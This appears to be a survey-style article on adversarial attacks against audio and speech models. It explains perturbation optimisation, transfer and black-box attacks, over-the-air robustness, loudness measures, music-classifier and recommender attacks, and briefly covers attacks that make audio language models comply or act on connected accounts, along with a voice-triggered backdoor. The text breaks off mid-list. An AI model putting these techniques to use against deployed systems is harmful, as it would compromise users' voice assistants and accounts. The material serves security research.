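# Adversarial attacks on audio classifiers and speech models

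## How audio models take in sound and what an attack changes

An adversarial attack on an audio model deliberately alters a sound so that the model makes a mistake, although a person would judge the sound essentially unchanged. The model may be a program that sorts music by genre, a speech recogniser (which turns speech into text) or a voice assistant with a large language model inside. Researchers call the altered sound an adversarial example and the change, usually a quiet signal added to the recording, the perturbation. The attacker accepts any wrong output in an untargeted attack but wants a particular one in a targeted attack, such as a sentence that nobody spoke.

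The idea of adversarial attacks came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found changes to photographs that people could hardly see but that made a neural network mislabel them, and they coined the term "adversarial examples". On handwritten digits, a network still got about half the images right after random noise had made them barely legible, but none after much smaller, deliberately computed changes. Many of the altered images also misled networks with a different design or different training images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that one quick calculation was enough to make such images. Attacks on music classifiers followed in 2015. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made a speech recogniser transcribe any phrase they chose.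 A later survey, *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Neural Network-Based Voice Processing Systems* (2021), credits them with bringing the concept to audio, though they cite earlier untargeted attacks on audio systems.

### Waveforms and spectrograms

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter records that voltage as a whole number many thousands of times a second. Carlini and Wagner attacked audio with 16,000 of these numbers, called samples, per second, each a signed 16-bit value between −32,768 and 32,767. This is still the usual format for speech models. The list of samples is the waveform, and five seconds of speech gives a waveform of 80,000 samples. An attack adds a second list of the same length, the perturbation, to the waveform sample by sample to produce the adversarial example.

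Some models take the raw waveform, but most convert it first. To compute a spectrogram, a program cuts the waveform into short slices, called frames, and measures the energy at each frequency in each one. A mel spectrogram then groups the frequencies into bands that are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly matching the resolution of human hearing. DeepSpeech, the speech recogniser in the 2018 attack, used a related but more compressed representation, the mel-frequency cepstrum. It computed 50 frames a second, or one every 320 samples.

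The conversion keeps the energy at each frequency but drops the phase (the point in its cycle at which each frequency starts), so many different waveforms share one spectrogram. The 2021 survey describes an attack that exploits this by scrambling the phase and leaving the energies alone. For quiet perturbations, it matters more that the conversion consists of arithmetic a computer can differentiate. An attacker can calculate, in one pass through the network and the conversion, how a small change to each of the 80,000 samples would shift the model's final output. Earlier attackers had found this hard to do through the cepstrum, but Carlini and Wagner managed it, so their method yields an ordinary sound file. An attacker who alters only the spectrogram still has to find a sound that produces it.

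### Classifiers, speech recognisers and audio language models

A classifier takes a whole clip, assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list, and returns the most probable label. Genre taggers, spoken-command detectors and speaker identification programs all work this way. To change the result, a perturbation only has to make a different label the most probable.

A speech recogniser returns a sequence. For every frame, DeepSpeech gives a probability to each of 28 symbols (the letters, the space and a blank), and a further step turns these probabilities into text. OpenAI's Whisper writes one word or word fragment at a time from a vocabulary of more than 50,000, as Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TransferBreaker*. An untargeted attacker only needs to cause an error somewhere in the sequence, while a targeted attacker needs every symbol to match the planned text. This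 requires a loss function that scores whole sentences, which the section on DeepSpeech explains.

An audio language model is a large language model that takes sound and text as input and replies in text or speech. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the older and still common pipeline, in which a speech recogniser passes a transcript to a text-only language model. The transcript omits tone of voice and the speaker's identity, and an attacker has to make the recogniser write the desired words. In an end-to-end model, an encoder feeds its representation of the sound straight into the language model, so the sound can influence a reply or an action without being transcribed. The possible outputs are also far more varied. An attacker may want the model to comply instead of refusing, or to send a request to a connected bank or mailbox, and many different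 wordings would achieve either goal.

### The attack as an optimisation

Write x for the original waveform, δ for the perturbation and f for the model. A targeted attack with wanted output t then amounts to one problem:

find the smallest δ for which f(x + δ) = t

Every sample of x + δ must also stay within the 16-bit range. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way for images, and Carlini and Wagner did the same for speech, using a different measure to decide which δ is smallest.

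As it stands the problem is awkward to solve, because the condition f(x + δ) = t is all or nothing. Until the output flips, nothing indicates which direction is the promising one. Attackers therefore replace the condition with a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to t:

minimise size(δ) + c · loss(x + δ, t)

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the model relative to keeping the added noise quiet. If c is too low, the sound barely changes and the attack fails, and if it is too high, the attack works but adds more noise than necessary. Attackers usually try several values.

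In another formulation, the attacker limits the perturbation's loudness in advance by allowing no sample to change by more than ε, then searches within that limit for the perturbation that does the most damage. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases its account of both attack and defence on this formulation. Researchers who minimise the perturbation report how quiet it became, while those who fix a limit report how often the attack worked within it, so a success rate of 100% means little without knowing which method they used.

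Either way, the work rests on the gradient. During training, a computer calculates how the loss changes with each parameter of the network and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker holds the parameters still and calculates how the loss changes with each sample of the input. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one such step, where y is the correct output:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of loss(x, y) with respect to x)

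The attack moves every sample up or down by exactly ε, whichever direction raises the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version, which subtracts the step and replaces y with the target t. One second of sound at 16 kHz gets 16,000 tiny changes, all pushing the output in the same direction. A later section explains why their effects add up so strongly.

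A single step is accurate only if the loss rises in a nearly straight line from x to x′. Projected gradient descent avoids this assumption by taking many smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. If a step takes the perturbation outside the allowed set, the method projects it back to the nearest allowed point. When the limit is on the change to each audio sample, this means clipping any change that exceeds the limit. Mądry and colleagues ran the method from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and kept arriving at almost the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from small image classifiers, but the method has become a standard tool for audio as well. Nafez and colleagues used it on Whisper and other recent speech recognisers.

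### What the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, which are needed to compute a gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's outputs, but can compensate for the missing gradient in several ways.

An attacker can estimate the gradient by sending the model many slightly different inputs and measuring how its outputs change. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of an open-source library for testing models, describes a routine for this. Genetic algorithms don't use a gradient. The attacker starts from many copies of a recording with random noise added, keeps the copies that score best for the wanted output, mixes them, adds fresh noise and repeats. According to the 2021 survey, this takes a huge amount of computation.

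The alternative is to build the attack on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker can inspect, in the hope that the perturbation will transfer to the target. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their target was an image classifier hosted online by the company MetaMind, and they could observe only the label it gave each input. They used the service to label a small set of images and trained their own network on the results. They then used that network to create new images, altering existing ones in the directions where its output changed fastest, and repeated the labelling and training. The hosted model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built on the surrogate. The surrogate's exact design made relatively little difference.

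For speech, an attacker may not need to train a copy of the target model. Many organisations fine-tune a public speech recogniser on their own recordings and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues used the public original as the surrogate and never queried the private version. They measured the damage by word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct text. Across Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, the average rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. These conditions are about as favourable as an attacker could hope for, because the target is derived directly from the surrogate. The attack is also untargeted, so the attacker can corrupt the transcript but cannot choose what replaces it. Still, so many organisations start from public models that keeping the final parameters secret offers less protection than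 it seems to.

### Surviving a room

A perturbation computed for one exact list of numbers can easily stop working when a loudspeaker plays it. The speaker distorts the sound, the walls add echoes, other noises mix in, and the microphone records a different list. An attack that must still work after passing through a loudspeaker and a microphone is called an over-the-air attack.

The standard remedy again comes from images. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which means optimising a perturbation for its average success over many simulated conditions:

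maximise the average, over random transformations T, of [log-probability of t given T(x + δ)] − λ · [distance between T(x + δ) and T(x)]

The constant λ plays the same role as c above, but in the opposite direction. At every step the program draws new random transformations, applies them and calculates the gradient through them. For photographs, the transformations were rotations, changes of scale and lighting, and camera noise. The researchers also 3D-printed a toy turtle with a computed surface pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints. A baseball designed to be labelled an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100.

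To make an attack work over the air, the attacker simulates playback. According to the 2021 survey, one early method did this with recorded echoes, white noise and a filter that removes the frequencies a small loudspeaker cannot produce. Athalye and colleagues state as a general rule that the wider the range of conditions an attack must withstand, the larger the perturbation has to be. An over-the-air attack will therefore tend to be louder than one fed to the model as a file, so comparing the two on loudness alone is unfair to the over-the-air attack.

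### How loud is the perturbation?

Almost everyone who publishes an attack claims that the perturbation is quiet, but they support the claim with different numbers. The most common is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the original sound relative to that of the perturbation, in decibels. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives it as

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

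where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. Higher means a quieter perturbation. (The prose of the 2021 survey has this backwards, although the formula beside it is right.)

Every 10 dB multiplies the ratio of the original's power to the perturbation's by ten, so at 30 dB the perturbation has 1/1000 of the original's power. Because power grows with the square of amplitude, the perturbation has about 1/32 of the original's amplitude. If the samples of a speech recording typically lie around 3,000 units from zero, those of the perturbation lie around 95. Nafez and colleagues required at least 27 dB, which limits the perturbation to about 1/500 of the power and 1/22 of the amplitude.

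Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is computed over the whole clip, so it doesn't reflect where the noise falls. A hiss that is inaudible under a loud word may be obvious in the pause after it, but the SNR is the same in both cases. Segmental SNR partly corrects this by computing the ratio over short stretches and averaging the results. *Dompteur* (2021), a study of a defence for speech recognisers, used segmental SNR as a stand-in for perceived quality.

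Carlini and Wagner compared peaks instead. They expressed the largest sample of the perturbation and the largest sample of the original in decibels, then subtracted the second from the first. The result is negative, and a more negative number means a quieter perturbation. The first version of their attack averaged −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was about 1/35 of the speech's. They concede that the measure may be imperfect.

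The peak ratio and SNR can also rank two perturbations differently by loudness. Suppose a one-second clip has a peak of 10,000 units and a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 1,500. A steady hiss that moves every sample by 100 units gives a peak ratio of −40 dB and an SNR of 23.5 dB. A single click that moves one sample by 1,000 units gives a peak ratio of −20 dB and an SNR of about 46 dB. The click is therefore ten times louder than the hiss by peak ratio but far quieter by SNR. No formula converts one measure to the other, because the relationship depends on how the perturbation spreads over time.

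Other papers report only the maximum change per sample, in raw 16-bit units. *WaveGuard* (2021) lists maximums of 100 and 400 in earlier attacks and calls 500 fairly perceptible. But a change of 100 units is 40 dB below the peak of a recording that peaks at 10,000 and only 26 dB below the peak of one that peaks at 2,000, so these figures are also of little use for comparing attacks unless the recordings are equally loud.

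Perceptual scores are meant to match human hearing more closely. PESQ compares an altered recording with the original and grades its quality from −0.5 to 4.5. STOI estimates how intelligible the speech remains, with a maximum of 1. The two can rate the same clips very differently. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), speech perturbed at one strength scored about 0.90 on STOI, which is close to fully intelligible, but about 1.7 on PESQ, which is poor. According to the paper, both scores are less informative for music because they were designed for speech.

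The evidence is mixed on how well such scores match what people hear. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. The rank correlation between SNR and the ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the best existing score they tested reached 0.35. When volunteers instead chose the more similar of two altered clips, that score reached 0.44. These correlations are weak, but the alterations included pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20%. SNR is not a sensible measure of a pitch shift, so the low agreement probably comes partly from the mix of alterations. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), which describes an attack on a network that predicts how listeners would rate speech, had fourteen participants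 each rate 80 clips. PESQ matched their ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.90 for single clips. These two studies don't establish a general rule, but they suggest that PESQ is usable for noise added to speech and that no score in common use is usable for music.

The results of listening tests depend on what listeners are asked. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), listeners answered three questions about adversarial examples hidden beneath louder sounds and built to survive simulated rooms. They reported noise in 83% of these clips and 6% of clean ones. When asked to pick the original out of a pair, they succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked whether two clips were identical, they judged them different 71% of the time. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) used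 a looser test, with 25 people per clip. Listeners were asked whether anything sounded abnormal, whether they heard words, and which of eight phrases they heard. For five of the six clips, only one or two people picked the right phrase. This is good evidence that people don't recognize the hidden words, but it doesn't settle whether the clips sound odd. *Dompteur* used a third format, called MUSHRA, in which listeners rank several versions of a clip against a clean reference and a deliberately noisy one.

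*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) warns that online listening tests cannot control participants' headphones or hearing, and that a claim of imperceptibility requires testing in a soundproof chamber. The paper's own online test checked only whether the clips sounded plausible.

### Neighbouring attacks

An adversarial example is defined by a gap between what a listener hears and what a model outputs. Replayed recordings and cloned voices are often reported alongside adversarial examples, but they don't depend on that gap. A replayed recording is a person's real voice, and a cloned voice is an imitation that may fool people as well as machines. Usage varies, however. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, separates changes to the waveform from voice injection and speaker spoofing but classifies all of them as adversarial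 attacks.

Ultrasonic commands exploit the microphone, whose electronics shift sounds too high for humans to hear down into the range of speech. The speech recogniser then correctly transcribes the signal it receives. Carlini and Wagner note that inaudible commands, like garbled "hidden" commands, require the attacker to synthesise new audio, whereas a perturbation can make an existing recording carry a command.

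In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the model during training so that a chosen trigger later sets off a chosen output. A clean copy of the model would not react to that trigger. An adversarial example, by contrast, works on a model that nobody has tampered with. In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues showed that the trigger can be a particular person's ordinary voice. After malicious fine-tuning, new recordings of that person set off the planted output 90.2% of the time in Whisper-medium and 97.0% in Nvidia's Parakeet, while other speakers' clips set it off 1.7% and 0% of the time, respectively. The attacker needed access to the fine-tuning and as little as two minutes of the person's real speech, but did not need access to anything the person later said to the system.

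## Music-genre classifiers, 2015

The early adversarial attacks on music classifiers tested what the software had learned and had little to do with security. Researchers in music information retrieval, the field that builds software for searching, describing and recommending music, were reporting high scores at sorting recordings by genre, but some of their colleagues doubted that the software had learned anything about genre. *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) adapted the image attack of Szegedy and colleagues to test this. If a network recognises reggae, a change that leaves every note, word and instrument in place should not make it label a reggae recording as metal.

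### Two networks and two music collections

The researchers used two datasets. GTZAN, the most-used public one in the field, has 100 thirty-second excerpts in each of ten genres, including blues, disco and metal. The Latin Music Database is private and has 3,229 full tracks in ten categories, and they used the first 30 seconds of each track.

Both kinds of network took a spectrogram as input. Each frame covered 1,024 samples (46 milliseconds at 22,050 samples per second) and overlapped the previous frame by half. It consisted of 513 magnitudes, one for each frequency bin.

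The simpler design processed one frame at a time. It passed the frame's 513 numbers through three fully connected layers of 50 or 500 units and gave each genre a probability. A 30-second clip has about 1,290 frames, and the clip's label was the genre with the highest average probability across them. For GTZAN, the researchers followed an earlier study and added a second classifier, a random forest of 500 decision trees. It took the network's internal activations, summarised over five-second windows, and labelled the clip by majority vote.

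The other design was a convolutional network that took 100 frames at once, or 2.35 seconds of music. Its first layer slid 32 filters across the spectrogram, each 400 frequency steps tall and four frames wide. A tall filter can cover the harmonics of a single note together, though they spread over much of the audible spectrum. Image networks normally use small square filters.

### Turning an altered spectrogram back into sound

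The gradient for these networks gives a change to the spectrogram, but often no sound can produce the changed version. Frames overlap by half, so nearly every audio sample contributes to two of them. Suppose an attacker sets all the magnitudes of one frame to zero and leaves its neighbours alone. Only silence has a spectrum of zeros, so every sample in that frame must be silent. But half of those samples also belong to the previous frame and half to the next one, so silencing them would change the magnitudes of both neighbours.

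Kereliuk and colleagues dealt with this inside the attack. Write X for the original spectrogram, Xₖ for the version after k rounds and y for the genre the attacker wants. Each round has three steps, beginning with a move that makes y more probable:

V = Xₖ − μ · gradient of loss(Xₖ, y)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of y, summed over the clip, and μ sets the size of the move. (The published pseudocode adds the gradient, but the accompanying text describes descent, which requires subtracting it.)

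In the second step, the program replaces V with W, a spectrogram that a real sound can have. To compute W, it sets V's negative magnitudes to zero, attaches the phases of the original recording, converts the result into a waveform and computes the spectrogram of that waveform. This is one pass of a method that Griffin and Lim published in 1984, which normally repeats the conversion many times to get closer to the starting magnitudes. Kereliuk and colleagues found that a single pass was enough.

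The last step enforces the limit on loudness:

Xₖ₊₁ = (W + ν · X) / (1 + ν), where ν = max(0, size(W − X) / limit − 1)

For a minimum SNR of 15 dB, the limit is the size of X divided by about 5.6. If the change is within the limit, ν is zero and W is kept. If the change is twice as large as allowed, ν is 1 and the new spectrogram lies halfway between W and the original, exactly on the limit. A mixture of two valid spectrograms may not be valid, so whenever the change exceeds the limit, the result only approximates the spectrogram of a real sound. The projection in the next round corrects this, but no projection follows the final round.

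The search stops when the network's average confidence in y reaches a chosen level or after 100 rounds.

### One song, ten genres

The same three researchers had first tried the attack in a shorter conference paper, *Deep Learning, Audio Adversaries, and Music Content Analysis* (2015). They could make a frame-by-frame network give any output they chose, so that it was always right, always wrong, or labelled everything as jazz. Simple filtering of the input did not stop the attack.

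For the longer paper, they took ten recordings with an equestrian theme, from Rossini's *William Tell* overture to the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses", and tried to make the classifier assign each one to all ten GTZAN genres in turn. They succeeded in every case but one. When they required a confidence of at least 0.5, the perturbations averaged an SNR of 34.5 dB, or about 1/53 of the music's amplitude. When they required at least 0.9, the average was 26.8 dB, or about 1/22.

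Kereliuk and colleagues called these changes "certainly perceptible", unlike the changes to photographs in earlier image work, but they judged the distortion very minor and the music exactly the same in pitch, rhythm, lyrics and instrumentation. They reported no listening test with other people. The attack mostly altered high frequencies and left the low and middle range nearly untouched.

They then attacked whole test sets. On GTZAN, the attacker picked a target label at random for each clip, so the target was correct one time in ten. The system's accuracy fell from 0.49 to no better than chance, at an average SNR of 23.0 dB. The attack targeted only the network, but it also fooled the random forest that made the final decision. On the Latin data, the same attack reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.41, at 15.8 dB.

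In a further experiment on the Latin data, the researchers tried to make every answer wrong. They set the minimum SNR to −300 dB, which in practice removed the limit on how much the attack could change the input.

| Network (Latin data) | Accuracy, original clips | Accuracy, attacked clips | Mean SNR of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
| Frame by frame, adversarially trained | 0.55 | 0.06 | 36.5 dB |
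| Convolutional | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.56 | 0.21 | 9.7 dB |

The frame-by-frame network failed almost completely under perturbations with about 1/78 of the music's amplitude. The convolutional network still classified a fifth of the clips correctly, and fooling it on the others took perturbations with about a third of the music's amplitude. The loudest perturbation in the experiment was nearly as strong as the music. Perturbations this loud make the fall to 0.21 weak evidence of an adversarial weakness in the strict sense. The fall to 0.41 at 15.8 dB is better evidence, though that perturbation is still fairly loud. Kereliuk and colleagues did not know why the convolutional network was harder to fool.

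The table also includes an early attempt at a defence called adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. Training took between 50 and 200 passes through the data, which made the three-step attack too slow, so the researchers used a single gradient step towards a random label, as Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested. The trained networks performed somewhat worse on ordinary music and were almost as easy to attack as before. The researchers thought this was because a spectrogram has so many dimensions, and adversarial examples fill the space around it so densely, that training on a few of them does not protect against the rest.

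Accuracy alone is a harsh test of a defence, because an attacker with no limit on loudness can defeat almost any defence. The SNR column is a fairer test, because a working defence would at least force the attacker to make louder changes, but the SNR barely changed either. However, the training examples came from a weaker attack than the one used in the test, and according to the paper, they often confused the network without producing high confidence in a wrong label. The result is therefore little evidence about training against stronger attacks, which later researchers found more useful.

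### What the high scores measured

Kereliuk and colleagues had a second reason to distrust the scores, unrelated to attacks. All 100 pop excerpts in GTZAN come from four artists, with 25 excerpts each. A random split will almost certainly put all four artists in both the training and the test data. A network can then do well on pop by recognising the artists' voices and production styles.

The remedy is artist filtering, which divides the data so that no artist appears in both the training and test sets. The researchers did this by hand for GTZAN and removed 70 faulty files, including duplicates and distorted recordings. The best frame-based system scored 81.2% with a random division, and the same design scored 49.0% on the filtered data. None of the 16 configurations they tried scored much above 50%, while guessing would score 10%. Removing the duplicates also caused part of the drop, but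 the experiment cannot show how much.

The lower scores also weakened the evidence that deep networks learn better descriptions of music than hand-designed ones. Two earlier studies had reached that conclusion using random divisions of GTZAN. Kereliuk and colleagues built a basic classifier from hand-designed features (cepstral coefficients and a count of how often the waveform crosses zero), and on the filtered GTZAN data it matched or beat all but one of the deep systems. It did much worse than the networks on the Latin data, so the study showed that GTZAN doesn't support the claim, but not that the claim is false.

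Even 49% is far above chance. The probability of reaching that score by guessing is below 10⁻⁶², and for the Latin data it is below 10⁻²⁹⁰. Kereliuk and colleagues accept these figures but reject the conclusion that the network must have learned genre, because a system can also score well by exploiting regularities that come from how the dataset was assembled.

Another reply is that any correlation that raises the score is relevant by definition. They consider this circular, because the system is said to have relevant knowledge because it scores well, and to score well because it has relevant knowledge. The reply also ignores the purpose of the system, which is to help people find music. A listener who asks for pop doesn't want software that has memorised four singers. A system that relies on a shortcut can still be good enough for some uses, provided the shortcut also holds for the music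 involved.

### Horses

The equestrian playlist was a joke about Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in the early twentieth century for apparently doing arithmetic and tapping out the answers with his hoof. Many observers took his correct answers as evidence that he could do arithmetic. *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) recounts how controlled experiments eventually showed that he was responding to nearly undetectable, involuntary cues from his questioners.

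*A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) defines a "horse" as a system that appears to perform a remarkable human task but relies on characteristics unrelated to the task. Sturm passed the inputs of three leading systems through random, mild filters, similar to a listener adjusting a tone control, and kept the filters that moved the score in the direction he wanted. He could raise accuracy to perfect or lower it to chance with this method, which would now be called a black-box attack. His earlier paper, *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, examined how genre classifiers responded to equalisation.

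One system appears to have relied heavily on tempo. This deep network won an annual contest in Latin genre recognition in 2013 with an accuracy of 0.776. Its input described periodic patterns in the sound, which its designer hoped would reflect rhythm and metre. Sturm rebuilt it on a public collection of ballroom dances (cha-cha, jive, quickstep, rumba, tango and waltz). He and his colleagues then stretched or compressed the test recordings in time without changing their pitch. Changes of at most 6% could make the system's accuracy perfect or no better than guessing. Tempo matters in ballroom dancing, but a waltz played 6% faster is still a waltz. In *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen repeated the test on the Latin data, where tempo and genre seem only loosely related, and got a similar result.

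The evidence for the "horse" argument varies in strength. The artist-filtered scores and the tempo experiments test it directly, because each varies one factor that a person can name and checks whether the system depends on it. The gradient attack gives less specific evidence. It proves that a network's decision can depend on details without musical meaning, and the concentration of the changes in the high frequencies suggests where those details lie. But a network might use sensible features on ordinary recordings and still fail on a change computed to defeat it. Kereliuk and colleagues presented their attack as closely related to Sturm's filters and time-stretching, except that it directly targets the weakest point. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, still count such attacks among the ways to find out what a music system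 relies on.

### Later attacks on music systems

In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) continued the search for irrelevant factors that people can name. They shifted the pitch of recordings and measured how a genre classifier's accuracy changed, since the exact frequency musicians tune to should not affect genre.

In *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021) avoided the Griffin–Lim step by changing the waveform directly, as Carlini and Wagner had done with speech, so every result was a real sound. They attacked a convolutional network that recognised twelve kinds of instrument and singing voice, often from a single note, where added noise is easier to hear than in a full mix. The network's accuracy was 83.5% on ordinary clips and 78.5% with random white noise added at an SNR of about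 43 dB. A targeted attack adapted from Carlini and Wagner's cut it to 9.4% at almost the same SNR. The same kind of attack made the network label all but four of 188 other clips "accordion".

Prinz and colleagues also found a potentially profitable use for such attacks. They attacked the method behind the recommender of FM4 Soundpark, a music service to which users can contribute songs. The recommender summarises each song's timbre as a statistical distribution and suggests the five songs with the most similar distributions. Methods of this type have a known flaw called hubness, in which a few points in a high-dimensional space end up close to a great many others. A few "hub" songs therefore appeared in recommendations constantly, while 5,631 of the service's 15,750 songs never appeared.

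The attacker takes an unpopular song and adds a quiet perturbation that moves its distribution towards that of a nearby hub, a song that appears in more than 25 other songs' recommendation lists. Initially, 4.1% of the songs were hubs. The attack turned a further 40.5% of the catalogue into hubs at an average SNR of 39 dB, with changes that were either inaudible or heard as a faint high-frequency noise in quiet passages. It also put about 92% of the never-recommended songs into at least one list. These figures are for songs attacked one at a time. With five places in each list, no more than about 19% of a catalogue could be hubs at once, so an uploader's advantage would shrink as others used the same attack. The attacker also has to know the algorithm and have the whole catalogue, which Prinz and colleagues acknowledge is a considerable requirement.

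*Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) addresses this weakness with Mutual Proximity, a method that rescales the distances between songs to account for how close each song is to all the others. A song that is near everything then no longer counts as a close match for anything in particular. The success rate of the attacks fell from about 44% to under 6%, including for attacks designed with the defence in mind. The defence worked by fixing the flaw that the attack exploited. Developers of genre classifiers could not do the same, because nobody had identified a single flaw behind the classifiers' errors.

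More recent attacks change the music itself as well as adding noise. *MAIA* (2025) queries a music system to find the segments of a piece that most influence its output, then rewrites them with a model that fills gaps in audio. The attacker doesn't need gradients. Attackers have also targeted copyright-matching systems, where the stakes are higher.

In the most recent test, *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) again used filters. They attacked two audio classifiers, including a current transformer called PaSST, on tasks that included naming the instrument in NSynth, a collection of about 306,000 notes. Their attack multiplies each frequency band of the spectrogram by a factor that stays constant for the whole clip, roughly as a different microphone or room would. This preserves the rhythm and gives the attacker only 128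 numbers to adjust for PaSST, one per band, compared with tens of thousands in a waveform attack. Accuracy still fell substantially on every dataset, even with small filter changes, although the developers had used several standard techniques to make the models tolerant of altered sound. On the instrument notes, the gradient-based search did not clearly beat random filters for the older network, which suggests that this network was fragile enough for random changes to expose its weaknesses. Dettmer and colleagues describe small filter changes as not easily noticeable, but they have not yet tested this with listeners.

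## Classifiers of spoken words and voice traits, 2017–2018

Kereliuk and colleagues attacked spectrograms, so in every round they had to replace the altered spectrogram with one that a real sound could have. This problem was worse for early attacks on speech, because many speech models use the mel-frequency cepstrum, which discards far more of the sound than a spectrogram does. In 2017 and early 2018, some researchers avoided the problem by changing the waveform directly, and others by using attacks that don't need the gradient.

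### Changing the samples directly

Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, attacked classifiers that judge how people speak, such as programs that identify a speaker, detect emotion or look for signs of illness in a voice. Earlier speech attacks had altered the cepstral features and then rebuilt a sound from them. Gong and Poellabauer objected that feature extraction reduces a frame of 160 to 320 samples to between 13 and 39 numbers, and no reconstruction can recover the lost detail, so a listener hears damage from the conversion as well as the attacker's change. They also objected that the smallest change to the features may be a large change to the sound, because most features do not vary linearly with amplitude.

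In one experiment, rebuilding speech from its cepstral features, with no attack added, distorted it as much as the adversarial perturbation did at ε = 0.101. A smaller perturbation, at ε = 0.08, was enough to reduce every classifier to guessing.

Modifying the waveform directly avoids both problems, because any list of samples within the permitted range is already a sound. But the attack then needs a gradient for every sample, so Gong and Poellabauer chose to attack a network that takes raw audio, which they call WaveRNN. Its first layers process the clip in 40-millisecond frames, and a recurrent layer then processes the frames in order, updating an internal state after each one.

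The recurrent layer caused a new difficulty because the gradient for an early sample has to pass back through every later state, and each step usually shrinks it. In a trained WaveRNN, the gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples, so an attack would have changed little except the end of the clip. Gong and Poellabauer built a surrogate, WaveCNN, that kept the design of the first layers but replaced the recurrent layer with convolutional ones. They computed perturbations on WaveCNN with two rounds of the fast gradient sign method and tested them on both networks.

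The recordings came from IEMOCAP, a collection of about 10,000 utterances by ten speakers.

| Task | Error from guessing | ε | WaveCNN error, before and after | WaveRNN error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 50% | 0.02 | 12%, 25% | 12%, 31% |
| Angry or sad | 50% | 0.015 | 15%, 42.5% | 16%, 48% |
| Which of four speakers | 75% | 0.032 | 29%, 44% | 31%, 62% |

The perturbations harmed WaveRNN more than they harmed the network they were built on. Gong and Poellabauer suggest that the perturbations transferred because the two networks, though trained separately, share the design of their first layers. The emotion and gender classifiers had similar error rates before the attack, but the emotion classifier failed much faster, so accuracy on ordinary speech was a poor predictor of robustness.

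The perturbations were not especially quiet. The researchers scaled each clip to values between 0 and 1, so if a clip's peaks filled that range, a change of 0.02 would be about 28 dB below the peak of the speech. Ten listeners judged the gender, emotion and naturalness of 15 clips. For the adversarial examples at ε = 0.02, they identified the emotion every time and the gender 98% of the time, and always called the clips natural. For unattacked clips rebuilt from cepstral features, the corresponding figures were 84%, 58% and 6%. This is good evidence against the older method of rebuilding clips from features, but it doesn't show that listeners missed the perturbations, because they also rated every clip with ordinary white noise as natural.

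### An attack that sees only the scores

In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a keyword spotter, a small convolutional network that recognises single spoken commands, implemented in TensorFlow. The network was 90% accurate on Speech Commands, a crowd-sourced collection of 65,000 one-second recordings of words such as "yes", "no", "stop" and "go".

The network took cepstral features as input, and Alzantot and colleagues believed there was no efficient way to compute a gradient through that conversion. Carlini and Wagner did exactly that in the same month. But avoiding the gradient has a more lasting advantage, which is that the attack works on a black box. The attacker submits a clip and reads back the probability of each label. Alzantot and colleagues searched for adversarial examples with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

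1. The program makes a population of copies of the original clip and adds random noise to some of the samples in each copy.
2. It sends every copy to the classifier and scores it by the probability of the target word. If the classifier already labels the best copy as the target, the search ends.
3. It picks pairs of parents at random, favouring copies with high scores.
4. It mixes each pair into a child (crossover) until the new population is as large as the old one.
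5. With a very small probability, it adds fresh random noise to the children (mutation), then returns to step 2 with the new population.

The chance of picking copy i in step 3 is

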